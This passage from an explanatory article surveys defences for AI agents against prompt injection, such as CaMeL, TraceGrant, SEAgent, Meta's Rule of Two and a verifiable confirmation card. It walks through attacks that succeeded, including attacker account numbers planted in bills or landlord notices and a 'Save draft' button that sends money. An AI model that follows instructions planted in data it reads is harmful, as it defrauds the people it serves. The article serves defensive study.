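2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a second model with no access to tools reads the email and returns only the requested values.
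4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policies and allows or refuses the call.

A prompt injection in the email may fool the second model, but it can only change a value, such as the account number. If the policy applied in the last step allows payments only to accounts in the company's own records, the interpreter won't pay the substituted account, but it also won't pay a genuine new one.

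Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. For example, an owner could require every plan that changes bank details to include a confirmation step before the change. If that step were missing, the planning model would get a chance to repair the plan.

### What the policies cost

Strict policies can stop an agent from doing much of its work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. CaMeL attempted each task three times with each of two language models. Without policies, it completed 67% of the attempts with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each, though the margin of error on so few tasks is about 27 percentage points either way.

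The policies prevented few attacks in return. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. About two thirds of the attacks needed a step that the plan would never contain, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop them.

Policies matter more when an attacker falsifies data instead of planting instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 25.0% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policies, 23.1% with ordinary policies and none with strict ones. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home whose owner asked the agent to let his daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and CaMeL let the attacker in even though its plan was correct.

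Researchers disagree somewhat about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning won't help, though, if the policy forbids a step that the task requires.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that avoids most of the loss. Its planning model can approve particular uses of outside data before the agent reads any. The agent completed 65% to 75% of the attempts, depending on the model, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the owner had asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues consider this the limit of defences that track where data comes from. An owner creates the same problem by telling the agent to update bank details according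 to the supplier's email.

CaMeL's tags can also miss a leak. The interpreter tags a variable only when the program changes it. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the variable stays untagged but can still reveal the secret. Garby and colleagues closed this gap in their own system, which has a computer-checked proof that data can't escape the tracking unless the plan explicitly allows it.

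### A contract for each task

A newer system, *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to let outside data fill in details without widening the agent's authority. Before the agent reads anything else, a language model turns the owner's request into a contract. The contract lists what the agent may do, which steps it must complete, where each sensitive detail (such as a recipient, account or amount) may come from, and how to verify the result. Ordinary software then checks every action against the contract and issues a permit that works once, for that exact action.

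Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant with CaMeL and an undefended agent, all running on the same model. They tested them on all of AgentDojo (97 tasks and 949 attack cases) and on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench.

| | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | Agent Security Bench: successful attacks | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed without an attack |
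|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.5% | 75.3% | 19.0% | 64.0% |
| TraceGrant | 0% | 80.7% | 0% | 80.5% |

CaMeL lost only ten percentage points on AgentDojo in this evaluation, so the large loss on the banking tasks may not be typical. TraceGrant took 32% longer per task than the undefended agent on AgentDojo and 41% longer on the other benchmark.

TraceGrant's zero on Agent Security Bench is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark attacks an agent by adding a malicious tool to its list of tools, and TraceGrant had already fixed its list of permitted tools by then.

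A harder test used 100 high-risk cases and attackers who knew how TraceGrant worked. Two attacks succeeded, and both put the attacker's bank account number into a document that the agent was supposed to use. In the first, the owner asked the agent to pay a bill. The contract allowed the bill to supply the recipient's account, so TraceGrant confirmed that the number came from the right file, and the money went to the attacker. In the second, the owner asked the agent to adjust the rent according to a notice from the landlord. The contract covered the amount but not the recipient, which was an optional field, and the attacker redirected the rent.

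Liao and colleagues suggest comparing such details with other sources, or asking the user before a critical one changes. For the supplier's email, the contract could require the account number to come from the company's own records. Someone would still have to decide when to change those records.

### Rules about where data may flow

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, takes a blunter approach. It uses mandatory access control, an operating-system method in which fixed rules decide what each program may do, whatever the program requests. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or unverified. It then records how information moves between tools while the agent works on a request.

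One of SEAgent's rules blocks any sensitive change that follows from unverified outside data. Reading an email brings in outside data, and replacing a supplier's bank details is a sensitive change, so SEAgent would block the supplier's request no matter how good its record is.

On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where the protected agent was about as accurate as an unprotected one in most tests. In one version of that benchmark, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks. But Ji and colleagues don't report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the protected agent could still complete. Some of those tasks require the agent to pay a bill described in a file, which could break the same rule as an attack.

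Two of SEAgent's settings need care. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap. And when a rule asks the user instead of blocking the action, the user can answer "Always allow this pattern". An owner who chose that after a genuine change of bank might never see the question again, because the exception applies to a path between tools, not to a particular sender.

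### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler approach limits which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent have no more than two of these in one session:

- reading untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without human approval or another reliable check. The supplier's request needs all three, since the agent has to read an outside email, open the supplier's record and change it.

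Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the company's. The agent could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, but that brings back the problem of patient attackers and stolen accounts. Alternatively, it could read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For bank details, the equivalent is an agent that can prepare the change but not save it.

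Meta gives no test results, so the rule's effects on attacks and usefulness are unknown. Two abilities can also be enough to cause harm. An agent with no access to private data could still follow instructions in a stranger's email and send customers false bank details in the company's name. The programmer Willison quotes a stricter principle from a paper on design patterns: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

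Meta concedes that the rule doesn't fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It also notes that users may confirm warnings blindly.

### Approving without reading

That warning is well founded. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

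According to the blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's study stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on.

These were programming commands, and a bookkeeper might do better with payments. A classifier might do worse with payments, because a thief's account number lacks the warning signs that dangerous commands often have. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour automation, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

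Asking people less often should help, but even at the start of a session they missed about five commands in six. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. But users may disagree with plans more often for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Showing what the agent is about to do

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the prompt is misleading. Many confirmation prompts describe an action in words from the language model or from a web page, and an attacker can influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers $5,000 to a criminal. An ordinary prompt asks whether to save the draft, and the user agrees.

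Their card, designed for agents that use a web browser, gets its information from the form that the browser is about to submit. Just before an action that is hard to undo, ordinary software reads the recipient, amount and destination from that form, compares them with the user's original request and flags anything the user didn't mention. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where a web page can't alter or cover it, and the default is to deny the action. When the browser submits the form, the software checks the recipient and amount again and stops the submission if either has changed since the user approved it.

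Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Their main results combine 293 trials with five language models.

| Confirmation | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program played the user and denied every action that the card flagged as high-risk. The zero therefore shows that the card flagged the attacks, not that a tired bookkeeper would have denied them. Irshad and colleagues say a study with real users is still needed.

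For the new bank details, the card would show the true account number and flag that it came from outside, but it would do the same if the supplier really had changed banks. The legitimate tasks in the test avoided this problem because the user had named every outside recipient. Denying every flagged action would block genuine changes of bank, so a reviewer who wanted to allow them would need another way to find out whose account it was.

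### Asking the supplier another way

Some tasks do require acting on what a sender says. Only the supplier knows that it has changed banks, so nothing in the company's records can confirm the new account. But the company can ask the supplier through a channel that the email's author doesn't control. Someone can phone a number that the company had on file before the email arrived and ask the supplier to read out the new account number. A phone number in the email is no use, since a thief would supply their own.

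The agent can extract the new details, prepare the change, find the old phone number and hold the supplier's payments until the call is made. The person who makes the call then enters the account number they heard instead of approving the one in the email. Entering a number is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a button.

If the company has 50 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, it has to make about ten such calls a year. Its staff can manage that even if they don't have time to review every invoice.

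Calling the supplier protects against a stolen mailbox, but not against a supplier who was dishonest from the start. That supplier would truthfully confirm the account, and would have no need to change the bank details because the original account was already theirs. To catch false invoices, the company still has to check them against its orders and deliveries.

### The work of writing rules

All these systems need someone to decide what the agent may do, and small companies rarely employ anyone for that. The software they build on may not help much. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of them limited what a hijacked agent could do by default. (Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that adds such limits.)

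Language models can write some of the rules. TraceGrant generates a contract for each task, and Ji and colleagues had a model label the tools before people corrected the labels. Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant's contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with human-written ones and found that none was more permissive. But the attack on the rent payment worked because a generated contract left out the recipient, so the human-written contract had apparently left it out too.

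The company could avoid much of this work by choosing a few rules that don't depend on the task. The agent may pay only accounts in the supplier file, and only a person who has phoned the supplier may change that file. Ordinary payment software can enforce both rules without interpreting any emails. But the rules must cover every way of moving money, including less obvious ones such as editing a scheduled payment. They also don't protect confidential documents, whose owners have to decide who may read each one.

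### What a trust score can still do

A trust score can still help if it only adds checks, so a high score should never replace a call to the supplier. The company might want a second person to confirm new bank details from a supplier with a low score. If a supplier's score falls suddenly, someone could call the supplier before it asks for anything.

These extra checks mostly catch careless and impatient senders, so the basic check has to apply to everyone.

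The score can also help to order the review queue, although the order may affect security if reviewers get worse as they tire. Reviewing low-scoring senders first would leave a patient attacker with a high score for a tired reviewer at the end. The reverse order would leave unfamiliar senders until then. The company could review changes to bank details first regardless of score, use the score to order routine requests, and keep each review session short.
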